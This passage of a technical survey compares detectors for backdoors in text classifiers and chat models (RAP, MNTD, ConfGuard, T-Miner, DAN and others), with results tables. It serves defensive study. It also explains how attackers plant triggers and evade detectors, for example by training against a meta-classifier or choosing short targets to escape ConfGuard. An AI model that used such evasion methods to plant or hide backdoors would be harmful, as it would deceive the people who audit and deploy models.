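Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT classifiers for reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and for toxic posts (Twitter and Jigsaw). The attacker inserted one trigger, either a sentence or a rare word, into each text. The embedding attack changed only the trigger word's embedding. The defender accepted false alarms on about 1% of the texts used to set the threshold, and the FRR on new texts was 0.7% to 1.6%. The table gives the FAR in percent.

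| Dataset | Attack | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentence | 27.78 | 99.23 | 1.35 |
| IMDB | Rare word | 3.88 | 7.72 | 0.20 |
| IMDB | Embedding | 1.12 | 6.58 | 0.52 |
| Yelp | Sentence | 31.02 | 99.53 | 0.07 |
| Yelp | Rare word | 31.38 | 3.46 | 0.00 |
| Yelp | Embedding | 48.01 | 3.62 | 0.02 |
| Amazon | Sentence | 1.37 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Amazon | Rare word | 5.08 | 4.76 | 0.01 |
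| Amazon | Embedding | 23.04 | 5.36 | 0.07 |
| Twitter | Sentence | 29.85 | 93.58 | 0.03 |
| Twitter | Rare word | 10.75 | 52.20 | 0.00 |
| Twitter | Embedding | 87.89 | 55.90 | 0.18 |
| Jigsaw | Sentence | 82.81 | 98.68 | 0.08 |
| Jigsaw | Rare word | 72.84 | 27.66 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | Embedding | 68.82 | 27.23 | 9.67 |

RAP had the lowest FAR in all 15 cases. Its highest FAR was 9.67%, against the embedding attack on Jigsaw, and accepting false alarms on 5% of clean texts lowered this only to 6.13%. STRIP did poorly even though the comparison favoured it. Yang and colleagues tested STRIP with 5% to 90% of the words replaced and reported its best result for each attack and dataset. The best percentage ranged from 5% to 70%, and a real defender could not choose it this way because they wouldn't know the attack.

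RAP also worked on models that had been fine-tuned further on clean data. Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, so RAP lowered the bounds to 0.05 and 0.2. With these bounds, its FAR ranged from 0% to 8.86%.

RAP did worse in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, a later paper by some of the same researchers. The test allowed more false alarms, with an FRR of about 5%, which should have lowered the FAR, but RAP still missed 43.60% of poisoned SST-2 film reviews with a sentence trigger. On Twitter, it missed 42.69% of poisoned texts in the embedding attack, compared with 0.09% at the same FRR in the original experiments, and 58.95% in an attack that trains the backdoor into the separate layers of the network. STRIP missed every poisoned text in that last attack on all three datasets. The differences between the two studies suggest that RAP's success depends on the particular backdoored model or on how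 successfully its word is trained.

Yang and colleagues warn that attackers who know about RAP could train against it. An attacker could add adversarial training on clean texts to make the model's predictions on them more stable too. The drops for clean and poisoned texts would then overlap, and no threshold could separate them well. Yang and colleagues leave a defence against this to future work.

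### Testing every word in the vocabulary

Predictions can also reveal a backdoor before anyone uses the model. A simple scan inserts a candidate word into many clean texts and counts how often the predicted label changes. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) defines the "label flip rate" as the share of texts from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when they contain the trigger. The rate was 4.2% for a clean model, because even a clean model makes some mistakes, and 100% for backdoored versions of the same model.

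In *WeDef*, Jin, Wang and Shang (2022) turned this measure into a detector to compare with their own method. They inserted one word at a time into 100 clean texts and treated it as a trigger if more than 90% of the predictions flipped. Where a suspected word appeared in the training data, they checked whether removing it changed the prediction, then trained a new model on the cleaned data. The table gives the new model's attack success rate in percent. A model trained without poisoned examples also misclassifies some texts as the target label, so the last column gives its rate on word triggers.

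| Dataset | Words | Sentences | Syntax | Clean training, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 18.34 | 98.31 | 99.72 | 16.72 |
| SST-2 | 13.08 | 99.93 | 96.21 | 12.73 |
| AG News | 3.51 | 99.89 | 99.69 | 3.05 |

The scan removed word triggers almost completely but had no useful effect on the other triggers. A single word from a trigger sentence does not flip enough labels, and a syntactic trigger contains no special word to find. Extending the scan to phrases requires far more predictions. With the 9,000-word vocabulary of Azizi and colleagues' restaurant reviews, testing every word on 100 texts takes 900,000 predictions, and testing every ordered pair takes 8.1 billion.

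The high threshold can also miss a weakened backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, an attack prepared on a different dataset from the victim's flipped only 14.5% of the texts. A lower threshold would catch more weakened backdoors but also flag words that sway the model for ordinary reasons. The scan needs only labels, so a defender with text access can run it.

Jin and colleagues' own method doesn't require guessing the form of the trigger, but it does need the training data. They train a classifier using the class names instead of the labels, which may be false, and look for texts whose given label differs from the classifier's prediction. After two further rounds of cleaning, the better version of this method limited the success rate of sentence attacks to between 5% and 20% and that of syntactic attacks to between 10% and 17%.

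### MNTD: learning from the answers of many models

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) train a classifier to recognise backdoored models by their answers. Their method, MNTD, starts with thousands of small shadow models for the same task as the suspect model. Half are clean, and the other half contain backdoors with randomly chosen triggers, target labels and shares of poisoned data.

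The defender sends the same k queries to each shadow model and joins the outputs into one long vector, R_i(X), where X is the set of queries. With four labels and ten queries, the vector has 40 entries. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from this vector whether the model has a backdoor. Randomly chosen queries reveal little, because clean and backdoored models answer most of them alike. MNTD therefore adjusts the queries together with the parameters θ of the meta-classifier:

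min over θ and X of Σ_i L(META(R_i(X); θ), b_i)

where b_i is 1 for a backdoored shadow model and 0 for a clean one. The defender can compute gradients through the shadow models, having trained them. To judge a suspect model, it is then enough to send the final queries and give the outputs to the meta-classifier.

For images, this requires access only to the suspect model's output probabilities. Text is harder because gradients can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word. Xu and colleagues therefore tune the queries as embedding vectors, which need not correspond to real words, and feed them directly into the suspect model. This requires access to the model's embedding layer, so the text version of MNTD would not work on a rented model that accepts only ordinary text.

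In the text experiment, the task was to classify sentences from film reviews, and the triggers were phrases of one or two random words. The defender trained 4,096 shadow models with 2% of the original training data. With ten queries, MNTD separated 256 backdoored classifiers from 256 clean ones with an AUC of 0.892. Its average AUC over all the tasks, which also included images, speech and electricity records, was above 0.97. When it learned from clean shadow models alone, without backdoored examples, it did no better than guessing on text.

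An attacker who knows the meta-classifier and its queries can evade MNTD by including its score in the training loss of the backdoored model. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked and hardly affected the model's accuracy or the attack. To counter it, they gave the meta-classifier random parameters, kept these secret, and tuned only the queries. Attackers can then train only against a meta-classifier of their own. On text, this version reached an AUC of 0.968 against ordinary attacks and 0.948 against attackers who trained to evade it. It also did better than the original version against ordinary attacks, so the original may not have made the best use of its shadow models.

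Xu and colleagues say MNTD makes no assumptions about the attack, but their evidence for this comes mostly from data other than text. On images, MNTD recognised trigger shapes and attack methods that were absent from the shadow models. On text, the suspect and shadow models had the same kind of trigger, and the experiment included no sentence or syntactic triggers. The suspect models were also small convolutional networks rather than models like BERT.

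The compute needed to train shadow models also makes the method hard to use on larger models. For a simple task with images of handwritten digits, training 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours, after which checking each suspect model took less than three milliseconds. Someone who checks many similar classifiers only has to do this training once. For a language model with billions of parameters, training even the few hundred shadow models that were enough for digits would take a lot of compute.

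### ConfGuard: confident stretches in generated text

STRIP, RAP and label-flip scans assume a short list of labels. A generative model instead produces a long series of tokens, and its confidence in each one offers another signal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *ConfGuard* that backdoored models produce the attacker's target text with extremely high confidence from one token to the next, a pattern they call "sequence lock". In ordinary text, even a confident model regularly reaches points where several continuations are plausible.

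They attribute the pattern to repetition. If every poisoned example has the same target text, the model sees that text

F = |D| · E · λ

times during training, where |D| is the number of training examples, E the number of passes through them and λ the poisoned share. With 10,000 examples, three passes and 10% poison, the model sees the target 3,000 times, but each clean answer only three times. Earlier research on memorisation found that a language model was very likely to reproduce a text that had appeared 359 times in its training data.

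If the model gives more than ten consecutive tokens a probability above 0.99, ConfGuard stops it and flags the input as poisoned. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which many commercial services provide, so a customer can run it without the provider's help. It increases the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

The main experiments used three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The five attacks used rare words, syntax or one of three writing styles as triggers, and the target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The table gives FAR / FRR in percent, averaged over the attacks. Two of the datasets contain multiple-choice questions, and the third, UltraChat, contains conversations.

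| Model | SIQA (questions) | UltraChat (conversations) | CommonsenseQA (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 / 1.65 | 0.70 / 5.27 | 3.00 / 7.77 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.21 / 9.42 | 0.34 / 3.79 | 2.26 / 8.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 / 1.44 | 1.21 / 6.02 | 5.94 / 18.58 |

ConfGuard missed few attacks, but the miss rates count only poisoned inputs on which the model produced the complete target. False alarms were a bigger problem, and some rates were far above the averages. With a rare-word trigger and a web link as the target, ConfGuard flagged 60.12% of the clean CommonsenseQA questions put to Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already seen these or similar questions in its earlier training. False alarm rates on the conversations were more consistent, at about 3% to 7%. However, the models produced at most 50 tokens per answer, and a longer answer is more likely to contain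 a confident stretch by chance.

The strict rule helps limit false alarms. When Wang and colleagues judged each stretch by its perplexity instead, the average FRR on Llama rose to between 5.21% and 12.08%. Perplexity is an average, so several very confident tokens can make up for an uncertain one, whereas ConfGuard resets its count at the first uncertain token. The best stretch length was about 14 tokens for SIQA and UltraChat but about nine for CommonsenseQA.

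The repetition explanation fits these results and suggests that ConfGuard works less well when the target is repeated fewer times. By the formula above, training repeated the target about 10,000 times with SIQA, 4,000 times with UltraChat and 1,950 times with CommonsenseQA, where ConfGuard missed the most attacks. Detection got worse when Wang and colleagues reduced the poisoned share on CommonsenseQA, and they suggest that too few poisoned examples cannot produce a strong sequence lock. Real attackers may need far fewer repetitions than these experiments used, since the backdoors of Souly and colleagues worked with 250 poisoned documents.

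ConfGuard also depends on a fixed target text of more than ten tokens. An attacker could evade it by choosing a shorter target, or by training the model to produce a type of behaviour in varying words. The gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues would probably go undetected too, because a model that produces random tokens has no fixed sequence to predict with high confidence.

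## T-Miner: generating possible triggers and looking for outliers

Inserting every word of a vocabulary into sample texts can expose a one-word trigger, but there are too many phrases to test this way. T-Miner trains a second network to generate phrases that make the suspect classifier change a text's label. It then checks whether any of these phrases has an unusual hidden representation. The method was the subject of a Virginia Tech thesis, *Defending Against Trojan Attacks on Neural Network-based Language Models* (2020), before Azizi and colleagues published it in 2021. Unlike MNTD, T-Miner does not need to learn from other backdoored models.

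### Training a generator on nonsense

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label negative restaurant reviews (the source class) as positive (the target class). The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so T-Miner trains its generator on a pair of labels with each in turn as the target.

T-Miner trains its generator on nonsense texts, each made of 15 random words from the classifier's vocabulary. The generator first learns to reproduce 100,000 of these texts without feedback from the classifier. The classifier then labels 5,000 nonsense texts, and the generator learns to alter them so that the classifier labels them differently. This works without real reviews as long as the trigger is effective in almost any context. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, "cf" was effective among random words.

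The generator adapts an earlier method for changing the style of a text, such as its sentiment, while keeping most of the content. An encoder turns a text x into a vector z, and a decoder writes a new text x̂ from z and a desired label c. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L_G = λ_R · L_R + λ_c · L_C + λ_div · L_div

- L_R, the reconstruction loss, is the cross-entropy between x and x̂. It grows as the new text departs from the old one, so it discourages unnecessary changes.
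- L_C, the classification loss, is the cross-entropy between the label c and the classifier's prediction for x̂. It is high when the classifier does not give the new text the desired label.
- L_div, the diversity loss, is the entropy of the changes within a batch of texts. It is low when the generator makes the same change to all of them.

The weights are λ_R = 1 for reconstruction, λ_c = 0.5 for classification and λ_div = 0.03 for diversity. Azizi and colleagues took the first two from the earlier method and found the third by trying several values.

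T-Miner uses the diversity loss because a generator could satisfy the reconstruction and classification losses by changing each text differently, adding "tasty" to one and "charming" to the next, whereas a trigger works on every text. For each batch, T-Miner subtracts the inputs from the outputs, limits the differences to between 0 and 1, normalises them and computes their Shannon entropy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the generator adds one word to each of four texts. The entropy is 2 bits if all four words are different and 0 if they are all the same. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the generator towards a single change that works on many texts.

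Gradients can't pass through a choice between separate words, so during training the decoder gives the classifier a vector of probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position. The gradient of the classification loss can then flow back through the classifier into the decoder, which is why T-Miner needs the classifier's weights.

### From generated phrases to a verdict

After training, T-Miner passes 1,000 nonsense texts from the source class through the generator. At each position the decoder picks the most probable word. The output words that are not in the input, kept in order, form a candidate phrase. In one example from the paper, the generator turned "expansion bernard destined whisky" into "expansion nail destined suspense". The candidate is "nail suspense", two of the three words in "nail biting suspense", a trigger used in the experiments.

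Picking the most probable word each time is a greedy search, and one wrong word can lead the decoder away from the trigger. T-Miner therefore also tries the five next-best words at each changed position, substituting one at a time. A two-word candidate such as "nail suspense" yields ten more candidates, five with a different first word and five with a different second word. Azizi and colleagues call this top-K search, with K = 5.

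T-Miner then filters out weak candidates. It inserts each candidate at a random position in 200 nonsense texts from the source class and keeps it if this changes the classifier's prediction to the target class for at least 60% of them. Azizi and colleagues checked whether this rate predicts the effect on real texts. Candidates that flipped 60% of nonsense texts flipped 52% of real news items, 63% of restaurant reviews, 71% of tweets, 93% of film reviews and 97% of items in a fake-news dataset. The threshold is therefore much stricter for some tasks than for others.

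To look for outliers, T-Miner feeds the remaining phrases to the classifier on their own and records the vectors of the last hidden layer. For comparison, it does the same with 1,000 auxiliary phrases, which are random word sequences that the classifier assigns to the target class. Their lengths follow the same distribution as the candidates'.

These vectors can have thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which they vary most, and T-Miner keeps enough directions to explain 95% of the variance. That left two to five dimensions for restaurant and film reviews and 181 to 480 for news.

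T-Miner then uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, to find isolated points. A point is in a dense region if enough other points lie within a distance ε of it. A point that is neither in a dense region nor within ε of one is an outlier. T-Miner sets the required number of neighbours to the logarithm of the number of points, which is about seven for 1,100 phrases if the logarithm is natural. It flags the classifier if there is at least one outlier.

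The verdict depends on ε. If it is too small, ordinary phrases become outliers, and if it is too large, trigger phrases merge with the rest. Azizi and colleagues estimate ε with a procedure from the inventors of DBSCAN, but in their published code the operator has to enter it by hand.

Training the generator to reproduce nonsense took an average of 57 minutes on one graphics card, but the defender does this only once for each vocabulary. The remaining steps took 14.1 minutes per classifier for one pair of labels. A classifier with ten labels has 45 pairs, so a defender who doesn't know the target would need more than ten hours at that rate. Checking more pairs also raises the chance of a false alarm.

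### Why flipping the label is not enough

The filter is not sufficient because the universal adversarial perturbations mentioned earlier can also flip predictions on most texts in clean models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short word sequences that force a particular prediction on any input. In models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, such sequences cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on examples where it does. Many of the sequences are meaningless, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) quotes from that work.

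A single ordinary word can have the same effect. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the word "tomatoes" could flip a normally trained sentiment classifier's predictions on 90% of the test reviews. They examined 56 models from the internet, most of them image classifiers, and found at least one comparable weakness in each.

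Tao and colleagues call these weaknesses natural backdoors, and use "universal adversarial perturbation" only for a narrower kind of attack that makes very small changes to the input. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, distinguish natural backdoors, which come from accidental patterns in the training data, from universal adversarial perturbations, which are artificial disturbances found by optimisation. Either could pass T-Miner's filter, so "universal adversarial perturbation" covers both here.

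How often clean models produce such phrases probably depends on the task. Chen and colleagues searched clean models of program code for variable and function names that would change the output. Of the 38 combinations of model and target for which they report a success rate, only two exceeded 60%. For sentiment analysis, by contrast, Liu, Shen and colleagues say in *PICCOLO* that it is easy to find a sequence of words that flips a model's prediction for every clean sentence, even if the model is clean.

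A defender can try to separate planted triggers from natural ones by strength. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, assume that the best phrase found in a backdoored model has a much lower loss than the best one in a clean model, so a defender can set a threshold on the loss. But Tao and colleagues found that natural triggers were often smaller than planted ones, which suggests that strength alone can mislead.

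T-Miner instead relies on the assumption that a planted trigger produces an unusual hidden representation, while a universal perturbation looks more like other phrases of the target class. The idea comes from earlier work on detecting poisoned training data. In Azizi and colleagues' experiments, the auxiliary phrases formed one large cluster. Universal perturbations usually joined this cluster when there were few and formed their own when there were many. In every backdoored model in the main test, at least one phrase containing a trigger word lay far from these clusters.

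Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in CodeBERT, a model of program code. In a backdoored version, inputs with the planted trigger separated from clean inputs in the deeper layers, while in a clean version, inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed with the others. This supports T-Miner's assumption, but the evidence comes from snippets of program code rather than short standalone phrases. The inputs with planted triggers also formed clusters, whereas DBSCAN flags isolated points. If T-Miner generated many similar trigger phrases, they could form a cluster that DBSCAN would not flag.

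### The main test

Azizi and colleagues ran T-Miner on the 240 backdoored and 240 clean classifiers described earlier. The triggers had one to four words, with equal numbers of each length. The news task has twice as many models because it covers two pairs of labels. The table shows the errors with greedy search and with top-K search.

| Task | Backdoored / clean models | Greedy: missed | Greedy: false alarms | Top-K: missed | Top-K: false alarms |
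|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 40 / 40 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 40 / 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Film reviews | 40 / 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| News topics | 80 / 80 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake news | 40 / 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With top-K search, T-Miner detected every backdoored model and raised three false alarms. It therefore classified 477 of 480 models correctly, or 99.4%, but Azizi and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.75%. Dividing the three errors by 240 instead of 480 gives the published figure. Their figure for greedy search, 87.5%, also seems too low, since 29 errors in 480 give 94.0%.

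The greedy search failed in two ways. In the hate-speech task, it recovered part of a three- or four-word trigger, but that part flipped too few texts to pass the filter. In the news task, all 19 misses came from models whose trigger made them classify world news as sports. The generator produced the sports-related words "nba", "nascar" and "stadium" instead of the trigger, and these also flipped too few texts.

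The diversity loss made a large difference. When Azizi and colleagues removed it and repeated the test on 50 backdoored models, ten from each task, T-Miner missed 16. In seven cases the generator produced no trigger words, and in the other nine the filter rejected the candidates that contained trigger words.

Liu and colleagues later tested T-Miner on 103 classifiers they trained on the same kind of restaurant reviews. It caught 56 of 64 backdoored models and raised false alarms on four of 39 clean ones, an accuracy of 88.3%. They explain the gap from the original results by saying that those results covered only a subset of the models, and they report consistent results on that subset. Their classifiers also used GRU recurrent networks instead of LSTMs, so the test was not an exact repetition.

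Liu and colleagues also tried searching more directly for words that change the predicted label of clean texts, without an outlier step. This search caught 57 of the 64 backdoored models, raised no false alarms, and took 32 seconds per model, compared with about 30 minutes for T-Miner. It used up to 20 clean sentences per label, which T-Miner doesn't require. For simple classifiers like these, a defender who has a few clean texts may therefore not need an outlier test.

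### How much of the trigger T-Miner recovers

T-Miner recovered at least one trigger word from every backdoored model in the main test, but it rarely recovered a complete trigger phrase. The table totals the results across all five tasks.

| Trigger length | One word recovered | Two words | Three words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 60 | – | – | – |
| 2 words | 44 | 16 | – | – |
| 3 words | 40 | 18 | 2 | – |
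| 4 words | 41 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

T-Miner recovered all 60 one-word triggers but only 18 of the 180 longer ones in full. Partial triggers were enough for a correct verdict because the generator combined them with other influential words. For example, one restaurant classifier had the trigger "white stuffed meatballs". T-Miner recovered only "stuffed", but it also produced the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful", which flipped the classifier's label for 98% of the nonsense texts and became an outlier.

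It is unclear how much "stuffed" contributed to this effect. "Wonderful" is a strongly positive word and might also flip a clean classifier's predictions on many nonsense texts. A defender could test the effect of "stuffed" by inserting only "goto wonderful". If the success rate fell sharply, "stuffed" would be a plausible part of a trigger.

Recovering only part of a trigger matters less for detecting a trojan than for responding to it. Azizi and colleagues suggest using the recovered trigger to identify and block people who send malicious inputs. A restaurant site that blocked people for using the word "stuffed" alone would also block honest reviews of stuffed peppers. Shen and colleagues remove a backdoor by retraining the model to stay accurate on clean texts but stop giving the target label when the recovered trigger is present. They consider an accurate estimate of the trigger crucial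 for this.

### The false alarms

All three false alarms in the main test came from clean restaurant classifiers. The outliers were phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal" and "delicious wonderful perfect". Such words were so common in positive reviews ("delicious" appeared in 20% of them and "amazing" in 15%) that the classifiers had learned to associate them strongly with the positive label. Azizi and colleagues compare this to the way a backdoored model learns its trigger from poisoned examples, and suggest that such phrases can count as inherent triggers in the dataset.

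The comparison is reasonable as far as training is concerned, because in both cases the same words repeatedly appear with the same label. The attacks in the main test poisoned 10% of the training examples, and "delicious" appeared in 20% of positive reviews.

A person reading the reviews, however, can tell the cases apart, because "delicious" expresses a positive opinion and "tomatoes" expresses none. Adding "delicious wonderful perfect" to a negative review makes its sentiment less clear, but a classifier that changes its prediction because of "tomatoes" has made a mistake. Tao and colleagues include this distinction in their definition of a backdoor by requiring that the trigger not change a human's judgement of the text. T-Miner cannot apply this test because it works on nonsense texts, which have no correct sentiment to preserve.

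Both kinds of phrase can come from the data. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to dataset composition, and partly to model architecture and training. Chen and colleagues also identify dataset bias as one cause, but found that the training procedure had little effect. If so, retraining a classifier on the same reviews would probably not prevent such false alarms.

A clean reference model could help to identify them. Wallace and colleagues found that universal triggers developed on one model also worked on others for every task they considered. "Delicious wonderful perfect" would therefore probably also flip the predictions of an independently trained restaurant classifier, whereas "white stuffed meatballs" should affect only the backdoored one. Liu and colleagues' scanner includes an optional check of this kind, which penalises candidate triggers that also flip a clean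 model's predictions. The check requires a trustworthy model for the same task.

T-Miner's false alarm rate averaged 1.25% over all tasks but was 7.5% for restaurant reviews. At the average rate, if ten of 1,000 downloaded classifiers had a backdoor, it would flag all ten and about twelve clean ones.

The false alarm rate was much higher for spam filters. Azizi and colleagues trained 40 clean filters on emails from Enron, and T-Miner flagged 16 of them. It also flagged all 40 backdoored filters, so it misclassified 20% of the 80 filters. Earlier research had found that even random changes to an email could greatly reduce the accuracy of classifiers trained on this data. Azizi and colleagues regard detecting this fragility as an unexpected benefit of T-Miner, but the defender can't tell from the alarm whether a filter is fragile or backdoored.

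### A correct verdict on the wrong evidence

The most difficult test for T-Miner used common words as triggers. Such words appear in many clean texts of both classes, so the classifier learns a weaker association between them and the target class. Azizi and colleagues built triggers of two to four words from the most frequent 5% of the vocabulary and trained 30 backdoored models for each task. They had to poison 25% of the training data instead of 10% to make these attacks reliable. Single common words did not make strong triggers even with more poisoned data.

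With top-K search, T-Miner flagged 125 of the 150 models. But in about half of these cases it had not found the trigger.

| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Flagged, with at least one trigger word recovered | 62 |
| Flagged, with no trigger word recovered | 63 |
| Missed | 25 |

In the 63 models where T-Miner recovered no trigger word, the outliers were universal perturbations, the same kind of phrase that caused the false alarms in clean restaurant classifiers. These models therefore count as successes only because the researchers knew they contained backdoors.

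These verdicts were probably not just luck. T-Miner flagged 63 (72%) of the 88 models for which the generator failed to recover a trigger word, but only 1.25% of clean models in the main test. The backdoor training may have made other phrases unusual to the classifier too. For instance, the wrong labels on a quarter of the data may have created accidental associations with words outside the trigger. In that case the universal perturbations would be a real symptom of poisoning. But Azizi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other differences between the two experiments could also have raised the rate.

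Whether such a verdict counts as detection depends on what the defender wants to do with it. A defender choosing between several downloaded classifiers can reject the flagged one, so a reliable symptom is enough. The defender would still need to know how often the symptom occurs in clean models for the same task, which can vary a lot, as it did with the spam filters.

The 63 verdicts are much less useful for any other purpose. The defender can't block the trigger or check incoming text for it, and retraining the classifier to resist the wrong phrase may leave the backdoor intact. The phrase also doesn't prove that a backdoor exists, because it might also flip a clean model. T-Miner found direct evidence of the backdoor in 62 of 150 models (41%), although it flagged 83%.

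Azizi and colleagues propose running the outlier step directly on the most frequent words. For hate speech, film reviews and news, the tasks where T-Miner had missed backdoored models, this produced an outlier in every backdoored model and in none of 40 clean ones. The defender doesn't have the training data but can estimate word frequencies from similar texts. For film reviews, 97% of the most frequent words were also among the most frequent in another review dataset.

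### Other attempts to evade T-Miner

Azizi and colleagues tried five other attacks that might evade T-Miner. The table shows the results with top-K search.

| Attack | Backdoored models | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger words scattered through the text | 50 | 0 |
| Extra training to make the trigger's representation less unusual | 30 | 0 |
| Ten different triggers in one model | 50 | 0 |
| Trigger that works only on texts of one class | 40 | 0 |
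| Weak backdoor that succeeds less than 60% of the time | 150 | 16 |

All 16 misses were hate-speech classifiers.

These attacks all used inserted words as triggers, so they don't cover style triggers, which a later detector, *CLIBE*, is designed to find. T-Miner's candidates are lists of added words, so they can't include a style. At best, T-Miner might flag a model with a style trigger because of some other phrase, as it did with the 63 models above.

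The classifiers were also small. Most were recurrent networks, and the fake-news classifier was a transformer with two attention heads. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that detectors that reconstruct triggers or intermediate representations are sensitive to the model's architecture and task. T-Miner does both. When Lyu and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers, its accuracy was only 54% to 67%.

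## Hidden representations of individual inputs

T-Miner looks for outliers among phrases it generates. A defender can also look for outliers among other texts, such as training examples or messages to a running model. If a trigger gives a text an unusual hidden representation, the defender can pick out that text without knowing the trigger.

### Why poisoned inputs may stand apart

A film-review classifier with the "cf" backdoor gives the positive label to favourable reviews and to negative reviews that contain "cf". It must still recognise negative reviews without "cf", so its hidden layers have to distinguish favourable from unfavourable language. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, therefore expected the hidden representation of a poisoned text to resemble those of clean texts from its original class, even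 though the model gives it the target label.

Their results on handwritten digits fit this explanation. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one target class and poisoned it with altered images of 4, 5 and 6. The poisoned images lay close to clean images of 4, 5 and 6. The digits 7, 8 and 9 were much less separated from one another, probably because training never required the model to tell them apart.

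Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, offer another reason. The trigger alone can predict the label, so training leads the network to amplify it. A trigger that is faint in the raw input can become a strong signal in the later layers. Both teams found that their methods worked on hidden representations but failed on raw images.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

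Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method searches a training set for poisoned examples. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's vector for every training example. For each label, the method reduces these vectors to ten dimensions and divides them into two clusters.

The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data. The defender checks whether a cluster contains poisoned examples by training a new classifier without that cluster and using it to classify the omitted examples. Clean examples mostly get the label they had in the dataset, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of their original class.

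In the text experiment, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews, perfectly separating the clean reviews from the poisoned ones. The test covered only one small classifier and one very conspicuous trigger.

Spectral signatures replace the clusters with a score for each example. Let r_i be the hidden representation of example i, r̄ the average for its label, and v the direction in which the representations vary most. The score is

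τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

If the poisoned examples lie far from the clean ones, they increase the variance of the data in their direction, so v points roughly towards them and their scores are high. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation is at least

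6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. At a poisoned share of 10%, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and at 1% about 24.5σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at shorter distances. In their tests on small images, it often removed all of the poison.

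Both methods clean a training set, so they are of no use to someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

### DAN: distance from clean texts in every layer

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* presents DAN, a defence that checks the inputs to a trained classifier. It needs a small set of clean, labelled texts. BERT places a special marker at the start of each text, and the vector at that position summarises the text for classification. DAN records this vector after each of BERT's 12 layers.

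For each layer i, DAN computes the average vector c_ij of the clean texts in each class j, and a covariance matrix Σ_i that describes how clean texts spread around these averages. It measures the distance of a new text x from the nearest class:

M_i(x) = min_j (f_i(x) − c_ij)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (f_i(x) − c_ij)

where f_i(x) is the vector of x in layer i. This is the (squared) Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if clean texts rarely vary in that direction.

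Distances in different layers have different scales, so DAN subtracts the average distance of clean texts in each layer and divides by the standard deviation. It estimates both from 20% of the clean texts, which it keeps out of the first step. The final score is the largest normalised distance in any layer. For example, if clean texts average a distance of 700 in layer 7, with a standard deviation of 50, an input at a distance of 1,000 scores 6, even if it looks ordinary in the other 11 layers.

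DAN uses all the layers because different attacks are detectable in different layers. The table shows the AUC for separating poisoned from clean film reviews using the distance in a single layer. The layer-wise attack trains the backdoor into separate layers. The data-free attack is a version of the embedding attack that doesn't require data from the task.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
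|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RIPPLES | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Layer-wise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Data-free embedding | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The last layer, which activation clustering uses, is a poor choice for most of these attacks. Poisoned and clean texts look more alike there, possibly because the model is about to give them the same label. Averaged over four of the attacks, DAN missed 69.55% of poisoned reviews when it used only the last layer, 23.16% when it used only layer 6, and 0.77% when it used all layers. Layer 7 alone might have done nearly as well here, but a defender could not have known that in advance.

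The next table compares the FAR of DAN and the earlier detectors, in percent and averaged over the six attacks. The thresholds allow false alarms on 5% of the clean validation texts.

| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 77.40 | 39.53 | 9.31 | 0.51 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 27.20 | 25.09 | 13.62 | 3.12 |
| Twitter (offensive posts) | 36.52 | 67.69 | 18.58 | 9.47 |

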